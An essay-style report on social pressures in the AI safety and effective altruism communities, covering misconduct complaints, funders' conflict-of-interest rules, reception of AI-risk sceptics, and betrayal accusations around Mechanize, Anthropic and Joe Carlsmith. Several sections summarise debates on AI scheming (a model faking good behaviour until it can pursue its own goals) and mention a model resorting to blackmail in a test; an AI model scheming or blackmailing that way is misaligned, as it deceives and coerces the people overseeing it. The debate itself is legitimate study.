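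Soares, of MIRI, replied that Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered, but that he felt she had misconstrued some of their conversations. He also worried that an answer from a former employer might deter other critics, and Taylor thanked him for saying so. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander was more critical. Taylor had also described her own psychotic break in late 2017 and other mental health crises around MIRI and CFAR. Alexander attributed most of these to a different circle of friends, which distrusted the two organisations and encouraged drug use. Taylor reported in a follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards*, that her post's score had fallen from above 200 before his comment to 61, while the comment's score had reached 382. The votes don't show whether readers turned against Taylor for her criticism or simply found Alexander's explanation better.

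Lightcone's head, Oliver Habryka, gave a second account when he explained why the office was closing. Several influential people had asked him to delete LessWrong posts or comments, or to act against their authors, without first posting a counter-argument. One of the claims they objected to was that OpenAI did not take AI alignment very seriously. Promising researchers told him they thought more clearly away from Berkeley, although he did not know whether their work showed it. Even though he had founded the office, he worried about being excluded from some inner circle. He also suspected that his gloom was partly nostalgia for a smaller, less professional community. A newcomer with a desk there would have risked more by complaining than Habryka, who controlled the forum and the building and whose organisation went on to open Lighthaven.

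### Complaints about sex, pay and control

Most of the widely read accounts from people who left are not about their views on AI. They are still relevant because a complaint about misconduct involves the same overlapping ties of housing, work and relationships as a disagreement about AI risk.

TIME interviewed more than 30 people, including seven women who described misconduct ranging from harassment to sexual assault. Many asked for anonymity because a small number of people and organisations control the good jobs in effective altruism. Sonia Joseph, an AI researcher who spoke under her own name, said that when she was 22, a prominent man in the field defended relationships between older men and very young women to her in a way that felt like grooming. She has since moved away from the movement, partly because of how it treats women. Another woman said that soon after she accused a man of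 sexual coercion, friends began to cut her off, often in text messages that seemed to follow a template.

In the Victorian house, the woman who helped run it passed on a misconduct allegation against her male co-leader and recommended that he step down. She and the accuser said the other residents then turned on her. He denied the allegations and said she was using them to take control of the house, but he eventually resigned. Julia Wise, who handles such complaints at the Centre for Effective Altruism, told TIME that she receives about 20 a year, ranging from uncomfortable remarks to serious allegations. She doubted that anyone could tell whether the rate was unusual, because the movement has no membership list. Bloomberg reported on abuse in rationalist circles the following month.

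Curzi wrote about Leverage Research, whose members combined psychological self-improvement with a plan to save the world. In passages Taylor quotes, Curzi describes trainers who did intimate psychological work with people they also lived with, relied on for friendship or made funding decisions about. A commenter in the discussion *Zoe Curzi's Experience with Leverage Research* had criticized the group anonymously for years to avoid consequences from friends who were more involved in it. One former member who had a better time there thought it might have helped that most of his friends were outside the group. In April 2022, Leverage published a report on its own inquiry into members' experiences.

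The dispute over Nonlinear, a small effective altruist organisation that supports AI safety projects, began with an application for desk space at Lightcone's office. In *Sharing Information About Nonlinear*, Ben Pace (2023) recalls that he was checking references for visitors to the office when he heard that former Nonlinear employees were afraid to speak. He spent 100 to 200 hours investigating. Two employees, whom he calls Alice and Chloe, had lived and travelled with the founders, who paid them about $1,000 a month plus room, board and travel. Pace concluded that both had good reason to fear retaliation. He also reports that co-founder Kat Woods told him she advised people not to hire or fund Alice, whom she considered untrustworthy.

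Nonlinear replied that the complaints came mostly from 2 of its 21 employees, who had wanted more money and felt isolated and persecuted. It disputed the claim that Alice could not live apart from the founders, saying she had spent two of four months living elsewhere. The blogger Ozy Brennan compared the two sides in *Practically a Book Review* and found that Pace's post contained at least three factual errors and that Woods's post systematically misrepresented Pace and Chloe. But Brennan found that the two sides mostly agreed about what had happened and disagreed about whether it was bad.

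Brennan argues that nobody could tell which relationship applied at a given moment. As Alice's mentor, Woods advised her on whom to spend time with, and as her housemate, Woods could see whether she obeyed. When Alice worried about money, Woods reassured her as a friend that it was anxiety, while also helping to decide her pay. The form of the pay also mattered, because free rent and travel end with the job, whereas an employee can save cash and use it to leave.

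### Why people want close ties anyway

People accept these risks because they get a lot from the arrangement. Constellation argues that a permanent office lets relationships develop over time and builds trust that a conference cannot. Similarly, Open Philanthropy said in 2017 that existing informal relationships with OpenAI's staff would help the two organisations talk productively. It is easier to ask a housemate than a stranger whether an idea is foolish, and a colleague who knows an applicant well can judge their work in minutes.

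The evidence that proximity produces collaboration is mixed. When Lightcone closed its office, Pace remarked that few new projects had come out of it except between people who already had a long history together. But a close network can spread warnings as well as suppress them. Pace found that people in the community gave surprisingly honest references, and he heard about Nonlinear through such contacts.

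Companionship may matter more than productivity. Someone who believes that AI could soon end the world will find few people outside the community who can discuss it calmly. Taylor found thoughtful colleagues at MIRI, did some of her best research there and did not regret going. But she and others grew distant from family and old friends, who did not understand why the work seemed so important. That made it harder to risk losing friends inside the community.

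Professional recognition also comes largely from inside the community. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field that found academic publishing too slow and built a parallel system for sharing research. A member who falls out with the community cannot count on a university department or a journal to vouch for their work.

### Rules on conflicts of interest

Large American foundations usually keep people out of decisions that involve their personal ties. The Hewlett Foundation's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2020) bars directors, advisers and staff from any decision in which they have a conflict. The MacArthur Foundation's *Conflicts of Interest* rules generally keep people with conflicts out of the grant process, and its general counsel reports every transaction involving a conflict to the audit committee each year.

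Funders close to the safety community have been more reluctant to exclude people. Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* says that ruling out grants to people its staff know would mean missing some of the best opportunities. Staff must disclose relevant relationships to those who approve a grant. Until August 2017, Open Philanthropy also published these relationships. It then stopped doing so by default and removed most of the old disclosures from its website, partly to protect the privacy of staff and grantees.

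Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires anyone who investigates grants to update a list of relatives, romantic partners, close friends, mentors and other relevant connections at least once a year. The legal team then recommends a remedy, which may be telling the other approvers, bringing in an independent reviewer or taking the investigator off the grant. Outsiders cannot check how often the team recommends each remedy.

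The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce existential risk, once drafted a policy on its members' personal ties to applicants. *Request for Feedback*, the draft policy, barred fund members from voting on an applicant who was their sexual or romantic partner or had been within the past year. Members could vote on housemates, metamours (a partner's other partners), earlier partners and close friends if the fund made the tie public. The draft roughly defined close friends as people who spent four hours a month together, and it placed no requirements on other friendships.

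Several readers thought this too lax. One suggested that a conflicted member could tell the others what they knew about an applicant and leave the vote to them. The draft's author replied that usually only one or two members understood a project well enough to judge it, and that they were also the most likely to know the applicant. Because the fund's part-time members could not spend more than an hour together on each grant, he said, the rest would end up voting on whether they trusted their colleague. He also thought that excluding grantmakers often would punish them for getting to know the people they funded. This is a real difficulty for a small fund, but it also means that the conflicts that most need a check are the hardest to keep out of the decision.

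Conflict-of-interest rules are mainly meant to stop funders from favouring their friends, but a dissenter is more likely to need protection from a former friend. The fund's draft suggested that members consider disclosing a past quarrel with an applicant, or the applicant's membership of a group they had clashed with, but did not require it. Coefficient Giving's published list mostly covers people an investigator would be inclined to help, so an investigator who had stopped speaking to an applicant over AI policy would have to report this under the catch-all for other interests.

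## How peers treat members who think the risk is lower

Most disagreements about AI risk take place in posts and comments, mainly on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and don't involve grant decisions. Anyone can look up how readers responded. Several writers there have argued that catastrophe is less likely than most of the safety community thinks.

### Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope

In late 2023, the machine-learning researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope launched a website called AI Optimists with an essay, "AI is easy to control". They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, partly because developers can inspect and adjust every part of a neural network, which nobody can do to a person.

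Critical replies came within days. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, wrote that he was much more pessimistic but happy to see Pope and Belrose engage in substantive discussion when personal attacks were growing on both sides. Belrose answered under his post on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's companion site for researchers, where her comment had the second-highest score of 16. Soares, of MIRI, posted *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* after only skimming the essay. He granted that access to a network's internals was a reason for hope, but thought researchers were learning to interpret them too slowly. *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* also objected that success in controlling systems weaker than people is poor evidence about controlling stronger ones. A reader of Soares's post asked for a dialogue between the two sides, saying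 that the career decisions of hundreds of people depended on the answer.

In February 2024, Belrose and Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* challenged a more specific fear, that an AI might *scheme*, or pretend to share its developers' aims until it could safely pursue its own. The researcher Joe Carlsmith had reasoned that far more goals would lead an AI to fake good behaviour in training than to behave well sincerely, so training should, other things equal, produce a schemer. Belrose and Pope replied that the same reasoning would show that neural networks cannot learn. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 of 100 million possible addition problems. Almost every function that fits those 992 answers gets most other sums wrong, yet such networks learn to solve new problems. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps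 0.1% or less.

Critics of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* answered that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong thing. Training favours simple functions, which is why networks can learn to add, but the critics thought many simple goals would also be bad for people. Carlsmith, who had commented on a draft, welcomed the essay and said it would be very good news if the arguments for scheming turned out to be bogus. The essay scored 84 on the EA Forum. When LessWrong members later reviewed it, one gave it a "very grudging +9", the highest mark, but cut this to +1 after reading a comment by Byrnes. Another was happy that Belrose and Pope had written it. *Counting arguments in AI safety* continued the debate in May 2026.

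Belrose and Pope have written mostly about the arguments over AI risk, not about how their peers treated them. In public, at least, those peers treated them as opponents worth answering.

### Alex Turner

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, once held something close to the community's usual view. In an undated Future of Life Institute profile, *Alex Turner*, he wrote that he thought AI would "go very wrong by default". By March 2024, when he published *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he had become more optimistic. He agreed with Belrose and Pope about counting arguments. He also dismissed as nonsense a passage in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom assumed that training an AI with rewards typically creates a system that seeks reward. Turner argued that in practice the reward mostly controls how strongly each example changes the network. He did not claim that making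 AI safe was easy, and he still worried about misuse by governments, concentrated power and people deliberately building autonomous agents. He counted himself among those misled by the old arguments, since he had spent thousands of hours proving theorems about power-seeking.

The essay began as a memo for a retreat, where Turner had dozens of conversations about it that he found interesting. It scored 182 on LessWrong, and the site's podcast, which narrates every post that scores 125 or more, included it. One commenter thought the chance of scheming was closer to 5% than 0.1%, but agreed with Turner's core point and called the essay the best write-up of that point on the site.

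Eight months later Turner moved his writing to his own website. He wrote that LessWrong and parts of the rationalist community did not meet his standards for discourse, truth-seeking, charity and community health. He planned to keep posting copies on LessWrong but, with a few exceptions, not to read the replies. When a reader of *Announcing turntrout.com, my new digital home* asked why, he answered that comments on LessWrong had been a source of "anxious and/or irritated rumination". Another reader, claiming to speak for all the site's commenters, said they were sad to see him go.

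Turner continued to work in the field after leaving the forum. MATS's *Alex Turner* lists him as a mentor in MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, and in *Team Shard*, Turner and Cloud used LessWrong to recruit people to work with them in the summer of 2026. When he announced his departure, he complained about how people argued but did not say that anyone had punished him for thinking the risk was lower. He had a high score and a good job, but still found the forum unpleasant enough to stop reading it.

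### titotal

The pseudonymous EA Forum writer titotal, a critic of effective altruism and especially of its views on AI risk, argued in 2024 against judging the debate by the quality of each side's advocates. In titotal's view, people who think AI may kill everyone have good reason to make a career of saying so, while people who doubt it usually work on something else. The few doubters who do write tend to be angry, amused or politically hostile, so their criticism is often worse even if they are right. titotal compared this to religion, where believers knock on doors and atheists rarely do.

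titotal's own account of being a sceptic is mixed. The community was "quite lovely" and gave lots of praise and encouragement. But the work took a great deal of time, was sometimes unpleasant and harmed titotal's mental health, and the many sceptical articles had not earned a cent. By titotal's estimate, AI safety organisations had about half a billion dollars in funding.

Sceptics complained more about neglect than hostility. titotal looked through a year of posts highlighted by the EA Forum and found at most one by an AI sceptic. A careful academic paper by the philosopher David Thorstad against the idea of runaway machine intelligence got modest upvotes and a few comments on the forum, while a hostile magazine article about effective altruism set off a mass discussion. Thorstad did have admirers, including JWS, who sometimes argued with him in the comments on his blog but listed it in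 *JWS's Shortform* among the year's best writing from outside the forum. Still, a sceptic who is politely ignored has little reason to spend dozens of hours on another paper.

### What karma can and cannot reveal

Readers of both forums vote posts and comments up or down, and the total is called karma. An ordinary vote is worth one or two points. A strong vote is worth more, and its weight grows with the voter's karma, so one from a long-standing member can count for eight points or more. Readers can also vote separately on whether they agree with a comment, which lets them reward a good case for a conclusion they reject. When someone argued that language models have no moral status, Violet Hour, an EA Forum member, told them it was good to see a sceptical view in public but still registered disagreement.

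Votes can work as a penalty. Posts with low scores soon drop out of sight, and LessWrong limits how often people can comment if their recent contributions have scored badly. Someone who mostly posts unpopular opinions may therefore be less able to answer critics. Members whose posts are popular gain voting power, which gives them more influence over what everyone sees.

A post's total score does not show how divided the voters were. Suppose a sceptical post receives 60 upvotes worth one point each and five strong downvotes worth eight each. It ends with 20 points, the same as a post with 20 one-point upvotes and no downvotes. Readers can see how many people voted, but not who they were or why they voted that way. A downvote may mean that the voter found the post wrong, rude, repetitive or unwelcome.

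The scores of the best-known posts do not suggest that voters simply punish optimism. Turner's essay did very well, while "The benefits and risks of optimism", a post criticising Belrose and Pope's project, ended at −7 on LessWrong and 3 on the EA Forum. But these are only a few posts, and they differ in quality. A fair test would compare equally good posts from each side, and even that would leave out people who never posted because they expected a bad reception. Votes also don't measure personal costs, such as lost friendships.

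### Pressure that nobody intends

A dissenter can face more criticism even if everyone treats both sides alike. Suppose 90 of a post's 100 readers think the risk is high and 10 think it is low, and one in ten readers replies to a post they disagree with. A post arguing that the risk is low will get nine critical replies, and one arguing that it is high will get one. If each reply takes half an hour to answer, the dissenter will need four and a half hours to answer them all, while the other writer will need 30 minutes. Each of the dissenter's critics has written only one reply and may not feel part of a crowd.

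The dissenter also has more to prove. People reach high estimates of AI risk by many routes, so a critic who rebuts one argument hears that the others still stand. Turner wrote that he could not address each of the million arguments for doom. Because the stakes are high, believers can also concede a lot without changing their plans. The commenter who preferred 5% to 0.1% agreed with Turner that scheming would probably not happen, but did not find a 5% chance very reassuring. This is reasonable, since a 5% chance of disaster would justify considerable effort.

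Critics often hear that they have misunderstood the arguments they criticize. Turner predicted that Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher, would accuse him of misunderstanding the "real" counting arguments. A commenter did reply that the people known for such arguments did not endorse the version Turner attacked, and gave several links because the discussion was so scattered. The commenter allowed that those people might be rationalizing after the fact. Critics do sometimes miss the point, but if the best version of an argument is spread over years of comments and conversations, an outsider can hardly know which version to answer, and an insider can always say the critic chose the wrong one.

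Being charged with ignorance can make even sympathetic readers timid. The LessWrong member who gave Belrose and Pope a grudging +9 had doubts about the critics' replies, but was "painfully aware that the problem might be on my end" and asked for help. People who think the risk is lower can also make this charge themselves. One person who had posted a list of arguments against AI risk said that people at a rationalist meetup were very confident in their views but had never heard many of the counterarguments. A commenter dismissed the list as largely wishful thinking.

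Deference to senior figures adds to the pressure. After visiting the Bay Area, the LessWrong member Quadratic Reciprocity wrote that prominent safety researchers' beliefs might be less well founded than expected, and that people treated some individuals like "popular kids". A newcomer who disagrees with a popular researcher seems to be claiming better judgement as well as a different opinion, an argument someone had made to Jessica Taylor about Yudkowsky. Soares admitted that he had only skimmed an essay he was answering, and said he was posting only because he had nothing more polished to offer, but he still got a serious hearing. An unknown sceptic who did the same would probably look careless.

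Other members leave without a quarrel. One EA Forum member had been enthusiastic around 2015, when the movement mainly worked on global poverty. A decade later, they wrote that advanced AI had come to dominate the movement and that they now disagreed with most of what effective altruism was about. AI was only part of the reason, since they also objected to the movement's jargon, its response to sexual harassment and much else. Readers replied sympathetically, and one urged them to stay. titotal had expected this kind of drift. As AI takes up more of the movement, people who doubt the danger have less reason to belong, however kindly others treat them. Each departure leaves the remaining members more in agreement and the next doubter a little more isolated.

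### Testimony that dissent is tolerated

Some of the strongest evidence against a large social cost comes from an EA Forum writer who long held very unorthodox views on AI. The writer could not recall anyone disliking them or thinking less of them for those views, and other effective altruists with unorthodox views had told them the same. In the writer's experience, people in some fan communities are much more likely to lose friends over an unapproved opinion about a minor character than effective altruists are over their views on AI. The writer had also reached the final round several times for jobs that involved writing about AI.

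The writer's explanation is that effective altruists, like rationalists, see finding the truth as a joint project. On this view, silencing people by any means other than argument, including ostracism and firing, leaves everyone more mistaken. Organisations in the movement have twice offered five-figure prizes for criticism of their work. The writer acknowledges that a dissenter may face eight people disagreeing at once, which is unpleasant, and that critics do better if they are famous or know the community's vocabulary.

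Other cases also suggest that peers tolerate this kind of dissent. AI Impacts, a research group within the safety community, published *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a long list of gaps in the argument for AI risk. A blogger who announced that he was no longer an "AI doomer" received hundreds of responses. In Deep Dish's *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom*, he called them mostly very good and said they had changed his mind about one part of his case. Rohin Shah, who told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in December 2025 that catastrophic misalignment was plausible but unlikely, holds one of the most senior jobs in the field, leading work on the safety of advanced AI at Google DeepMind.

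Others describe much colder treatment. One reader of a Transformer article about the field's insularity commented that a "normie" who joins a safety organisation without accepting its view of doom is "made to feel crazy or ostracized". Another described outsiders who take the courses, volunteer and finally get hired, but whose colleagues still treat them as intellectually inferior. These comments are anonymous and unverified. The EA Forum writer's evidence also has a weakness, because anyone the community had driven away would be less likely to be around to ask. None of this evidence shows how common ostracism is.

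Both could easily be true. Shah, Turner, Belrose and Pope had all done technical work, so they had something like the credits Hollander described. The Transformer readers were writing about newcomers, who have few credits and may not know the vocabulary. The setting also differs. An essayist can leave an online argument, but a new employee who doubts the danger has to sit through meetings about it with colleagues who may wonder why the newcomer took the job.

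Tone probably matters less than you might expect. Byrnes valued Belrose and Pope's willingness to argue about substance, but Turner called the thinking behind some policy proposals "total bogus" and still scored 182. Peers may more readily forgive a harsh tone from someone who has already shown that they understand the arguments and want the same outcome.

Peers probably also react differently to a member who acts on a lower estimate of the risk than to one who only argues for it. Readers of an essay that puts the risk at 1% can carry on with their work, and can treat the essay as help in finding the truth even if they think it is badly wrong. Matthew Barnett argued for years on the same forums that others were too pessimistic, and some people then accused him of betrayal when he co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work.

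## Accusations of betrayal against people who found or join AI companies

Barnett started Mechanize with two colleagues, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil. All three came from Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies how fast AI is improving and why. Besiroglu had co-founded Epoch in 2022. Open Philanthropy had funded it, and many people in the safety community thought of it as one of their own.

### The launch of Mechanize

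The founders announced in April 2025 that they wanted to make possible "the full automation of the economy". *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reported that they put the potential market at about $60 trillion a year, the total earnings of the world's workers. They predicted explosive growth and much higher living standards.

Mechanize builds simulated workplaces and sells them to the leading AI labs. A lab gives a model a task in one of these environments, such as finding the bug in an unfamiliar program. The software grades the result, and the lab uses the grade as a reward in training. Mechanize has started with software engineering. It does not train models itself, but its work is still capabilities work, since labs buy the environments to make their models better at people's jobs.

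Holly Elmore, the executive director of the campaign group PauseAI US, replied to Besiroglu's announcement on X: "You are a traitor." Another user took the news as near confirmation that Epoch's research had been contributing to the labs' work all along. Epoch publicly wished the founders luck, which some EA Forum members read as a quiet endorsement.

Barnett defended himself on the forum, writing that a prominent effective altruist, whom readers recognized as Elmore, had called him a "sellout and traitor" simply because he had co-founded an AI start-up. He said he disagreed with most of the movement about slowing AI down but still held its principles, such as using evidence to do good and refusing to discriminate against foreigners or animals. In his view, slowing AI had become a "sacred" value that united the community more strongly than those principles did. He also compared the reaction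 to the behaviour of a cult, but later admitted that this had probably provoked more anger than understanding.

Readers' replies did not always follow their views on AI risk. One who rejected much of Barnett's case still thought Elmore's post unreasonable and judged her for it, not him. Another believed that she sincerely felt betrayed, but thought it corrosive to make such an accusation in public based on a feeling. Others defended her. One said that she had only put into words what many people felt. This reader would not have used the word "traitor", because it turns a single act into a permanent trait, but was comfortable calling the company "a betrayal of sorts". Another objected that Barnett could no longer call the matter an academic disagreement, on the grounds that people may argue in a seminar that existence is bad, but society will still stop a murderer.

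When the score of Barnett's comment fell to −1, a reader who found his defence unpersuasive asked others not to vote it below zero, so that people would still see it. Several readers disputed that Elmore was still prominent in the movement. Her standing matters because one campaigner's insult is weak evidence of what a whole community thinks. But another reader said that people closer to the movement's mainstream had been upset about Mechanize too.

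### What the founders could have betrayed

Calling someone a traitor implies that they owed loyalty to a person, a group or a principle, and Barnett's critics had several such loyalties in mind.

The charge that Barnett betrayed his own principles is the easiest to rule out, because founding Mechanize was consistent with them. He had been arguing in public against slowing AI for at least two and a half years. He thought it unlikely that any single AI would grow strong enough to seize the world by surprise, and he thought that delay costs lives by postponing medical advances. He also held the much less common view that if AIs can have experiences that matter morally, a world in which they replaced people would still contain a civilisation of value. One reader thought he sometimes slid towards claiming that human extinction might be fine, and compared that claim to Nazi reasoning. Barnett answered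 that the death of humanity would be a devastating tragedy but would not end all value for ever. He did not sell out his principles for gain, since he held them before there was a company to profit from them.

Besiroglu and Erdil had posted less on the forum, but they had not hidden their views either. A reader who listened to three podcasts with Epoch's staff became very confident that none of the founders accepted the usual arguments for AI risk or identified with the safety community.

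That also weakens the charge that they betrayed the cause of AI safety, since people cannot easily desert a cause they never joined. Elmore's complaint that Mechanize was the opposite of keeping the world safe is a different one. It accuses the founders of doing harm, and if advanced AI is as dangerous as she believes, the harm is the same whoever does it. A stranger from a software firm could have founded an identical company without anyone calling him a traitor. (Some readers doubted that there would be much harm, because start-ups with enormous ambitions are common and most of them fail.)

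The accusation about money was more specific. One critic wrote that Barnett had accepted funding from people who wanted to slow AI down, and was now allegedly using the results to speed it up. After another reader objected, the critic revised this to say that the funders had wanted to understand trends in AI in order to make it safer. Barnett denied both versions. He said that he had never taken money earmarked for slowing AI, that Mechanize was a new company with separate funding, and that its founders did not plan on "meaningfully making use" of benchmarks, datasets or tools from their previous jobs. A reader correctly noted that "meaningfully" still allowed some use. But nobody in the exchange produced evidence that Mechanize had reused anything, and Barnett was entitled to complain that people kept treating the accusation as credible after he had denied it. Still, the founders had spent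 years learning how AI capabilities grow, on a salary that donors helped to pay, and they kept that expertise. It probably influenced their decision to start the company.

Barnett also called it absurd that an employee should have to follow a past funder's opinions indefinitely. He was right, but his critics did not need to claim that much. One of them proposed a temporary duty not to go straight to work for one side after receiving substantial resources from the other. Many professions have similar rules. A lawyer, for example, generally cannot drop a client and represent the opponent in the same dispute. This critic would probably have cleared Barnett of violating such a duty, but did not want others to conclude that no such duty exists.

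The dates matter if there is such a duty. Barnett had already left Epoch when the founders announced Mechanize, but Dyos reported that Besiroglu and Erdil intended to stay at Epoch for another month or so. Even a short cooling-off period would have ruled out what those two did. But people usually learn of such a restriction from a contract or the terms of a grant before they take the job, and none of the critics pointed to one.

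Besiroglu had also helped decide what Epoch told its donors. The critic who first raised the issue of funding later thought that Barnett might have done nothing wrong, and that Epoch's founders had either misrepresented the organisation or hired carelessly. There is little evidence of misrepresentation. Epoch raised money and advertised jobs on the EA Forum, where readers could easily assume that it shared their worries, but its stated purpose was to study AI. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, who did not join Mechanize, said he had helped start Epoch to gather evidence about AI and its risks, and had grown more sceptical of the risks as he learned more. He said his staff held a range of views.

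One reader asked whether an organisation whose views change in this way should return unspent donations. In early 2023, Epoch had sought enough money to last until September 2025, a long time in this field. Another reader asked in reply whether 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, should refund its donors because it had shifted its focus to AI. A rule on refunds would have to apply both to organisations that become more worried about AI and to those that become less worried.

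The best argument against Mechanize's founders is that they may have made it harder for funders to trust sceptics. A funder who wants good forecasts of AI has reason to support people who disagree with one another, because a team of like-minded people may all make the same mistake. But the funder also has to consider what the sceptics might do next. Suppose that having a sceptic on the team is worth 10 units to the funder, and that the funder would lose 40 if the sceptic left to start a capabilities company. If the chance of that is 20%, the expected loss is 8 and the funder should support the sceptic. If the funder raises that estimate to 30% because of Mechanize, the expected loss is 12, which is more than the sceptic is worth.

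One forum reader called Mechanize "a major burning of the commons" because it made it harder for funders to support a mix of opinions without accidentally advancing capabilities. The reader had also suggested that organisations should hire people who share their values. Someone replied that the better lesson was to check what an organisation believes before assuming that it cares about safety. If funders and employers choose to support only people who share their values, they will harm other sceptics, most of whom have no plans to start a company. This damage is real even if the founders broke no promise, but "traitor" is a poor word for it, because the harm comes from making funders and employers warier of other people.

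### The founders' reply to Yudkowsky and Soares

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, published in November, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) turned from the personal charge to the larger charge that their work would destroy the world. They answered Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, because they thought it was the closest to a standard case for AI doom.

The book argues that training an AI with anything like current methods will give it preferences alien to ours, and that once it is powerful enough, it will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. The founders complain that the chapter on this point relies on parables and cites almost no research on real systems. An online appendix lists real misbehaviour, such as a chatbot that praised Hitler and a model that resorted to blackmail in a test. The founders reply that people do these things too,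 so the examples fit the theory that AIs pick up human drives at least as well as the theory that their drives are alien.

The founders also argue that no observation could count against the book's theory. Yudkowsky and Soares discount an AI's friendly behaviour because its developers trained it to act that way and because many hidden goals might produce the same behaviour. The founders compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings biscuits to the office plans to poison everyone, which is possible but not reasonable to believe without specific evidence.

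The book also compares training to evolution, which selected people for reproduction but gave them other desires, such as a taste for ice cream. The founders think this is the wrong comparison because natural selection can only change genes, which contain nothing of what a brain learns during life. Training adjusts every connection in a neural network directly, so it is more like upbringing, which has fairly predictable results. For example, people raised where everyone condemns lending at interest generally come to condemn it. The founders also reject the claim that humanity gets only one try. They expect a long period in which AIs are powerful enough to cause trouble but too weak to take over, much as Microsoft is hard to shut down but cannot conquer the world. Developers would have that time to find and fix problems.

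A member of the EA Forum who liked the essay reposted it there, and readers mostly argued about its content. One replied that an AI may need to be very capable before it can deceive its developers, in which case the good behaviour of weaker models proves little. Another thought that alien preferences were a distraction, since a superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous enough. This objection is strong, because if AIs acquire human drives, some of those drives will be bad.

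The essay also argues against an unusually extreme position, that catastrophe is nearly certain. Refuting that position does not refute an estimate of 10% or 20%, and many people with estimates in that range were unhappy about Mechanize. The founders also described the book's method as closer to theology than science, which probably did not make these critics more sympathetic.

### Anthropic and its former allies

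Anthropic's founders, unlike Mechanize's, left their previous employer, OpenAI, because they considered it too careless. Nolan reports that former employees also cited personal conflicts between Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. People on the two sides had been close. According to a history published by To Vima, Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, was a friend of Dario's sister, Daniela, used to visit the siblings' group house, and had tried to recruit Dario when OpenAI began in 2015.

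Most of Anthropic's first employees came from the safety community, and the company had a safety team before it had a product. But from early on, some in the community feared that the company would speed up the race it was founded to make safer, because another capable developer gives rivals a reason to hurry and its successes attract more investment to the whole industry. Anthropic answers that it can start a "race to the top". If a company shows that it can build AI carefully and still make money, customers and recruits will come to expect the same care elsewhere, and rivals will have to compete on safety.

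Whether a friend who joins Anthropic looks like a traitor depends on whether the company is thought to add more risk than it removes. Suppose the chance of catastrophe would be 20% without the company, and that its presence adds two percentage points by making rivals hurry and removes three by producing safety methods that the rivals copy. The company then lowers the risk to 19%. Someone who expects those methods to fail on superintelligence will count only the two added points, and will see the friend as helping to raise the risk to 22%. The two friends may agree about everything else, including how dangerous the technology is.

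The accusation of broken principles has more force against Anthropic than against Mechanize, because Anthropic recruited staff and allies by appealing to its principles. A long critical essay on the EA Forum accuses its leaders of quietly retreating from safety commitments, misleading people who had relied on them, and lobbying against strong regulation. Responding to a similar essay on LessWrong, an Anthropic employee thought many of its factual claims were wrong and said they would otherwise have quit and spoken out years ago. Mowshowitz finds the company frustrating but credits it with taking bold stands that sometimes hurt it considerably, and considers its safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate.

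By November 2026, when Anthropic first sold shares to the public, some prominent former allies had openly broken with it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". On the first day of trading, more than 100 protesters, including former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, gathered outside the company's San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. The statement promoted in the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) directly accused the company of hypocrisy, saying that it warns against such AI "yet races to build it first".

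Dario Amodei had talked that morning about Anthropic's obsession with safety. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), the sale raised a record $81.3 billion. Critics worry partly about the company's size. Nolan's sources, including three former employees, said that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew to more than 5,000 people.

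Some people who work at AI companies share the protesters' fears about AI but disagree with them about whether someone with those fears should help build it. Fortune (2026) reported that when Coxon resigned, two senior safety researchers at Anthropic publicly agreed with parts of his warning. One of them, Evan Hubinger, added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on course to get one. Accusing such people of having abandoned their beliefs is therefore inaccurate.

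### Joe Carlsmith's move

Carlsmith, the philosopher whose argument about scheming was attacked by Belrose and Pope, faced that question in public. He joined Open Philanthropy in 2019 and later led the team that examined its main assumptions about AI. On 3 November 2025, he announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was leaving to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and the document that sets out how it should behave.

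He still gave a double-digit probability that technology like Anthropic's would destroy humanity's entire future, and he thought Anthropic itself had a serious chance of causing or playing an important role in human extinction or disempowerment. He believed nobody had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that a wiser world would not let any company try.

He joined Anthropic partly because he judged that it did more good than harm in expectation, mainly through the research, warnings and example that a frontier company can provide. He was less sure of this than he would have liked, and he was wary of hopes that depended on the company doing such things even when they would cripple its business. He thought some people could be right to work there even if the company did more harm than good overall, as long as their own work helped. Another reason was that he considered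 himself unusually well suited to the job.

Elmore called Carlsmith a "Sellout" on X and described his essay as "grade A cope", meaning an elaborate rationalization. In one way the charge fits Carlsmith better than Barnett, who thinks AI development is good and so needs no further excuse for a job that advances it. Carlsmith thinks AI development is terribly dangerous, so he needs an additional argument. He wrote that the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that somebody else will build it anyway, an argument that people in many industries have used to justify their own work.

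Carlsmith described at length the conflict of interest that a sellout would normally hide. He listed ways the job might bias him, including the pay and like-minded colleagues, and worried that Anthropic was already absorbing too much of the field's talent. He said that if he came to think joining was a mistake, he would admit it and leave. One critic complained that he had ignored the obvious alternative of working against the company, for example by campaigning for an international treaty. That was not quite fair, because he supported global restraint on AI development. He thought that people also needed to work on making AI safe, and that employees of AI companies could help bring restraint about.

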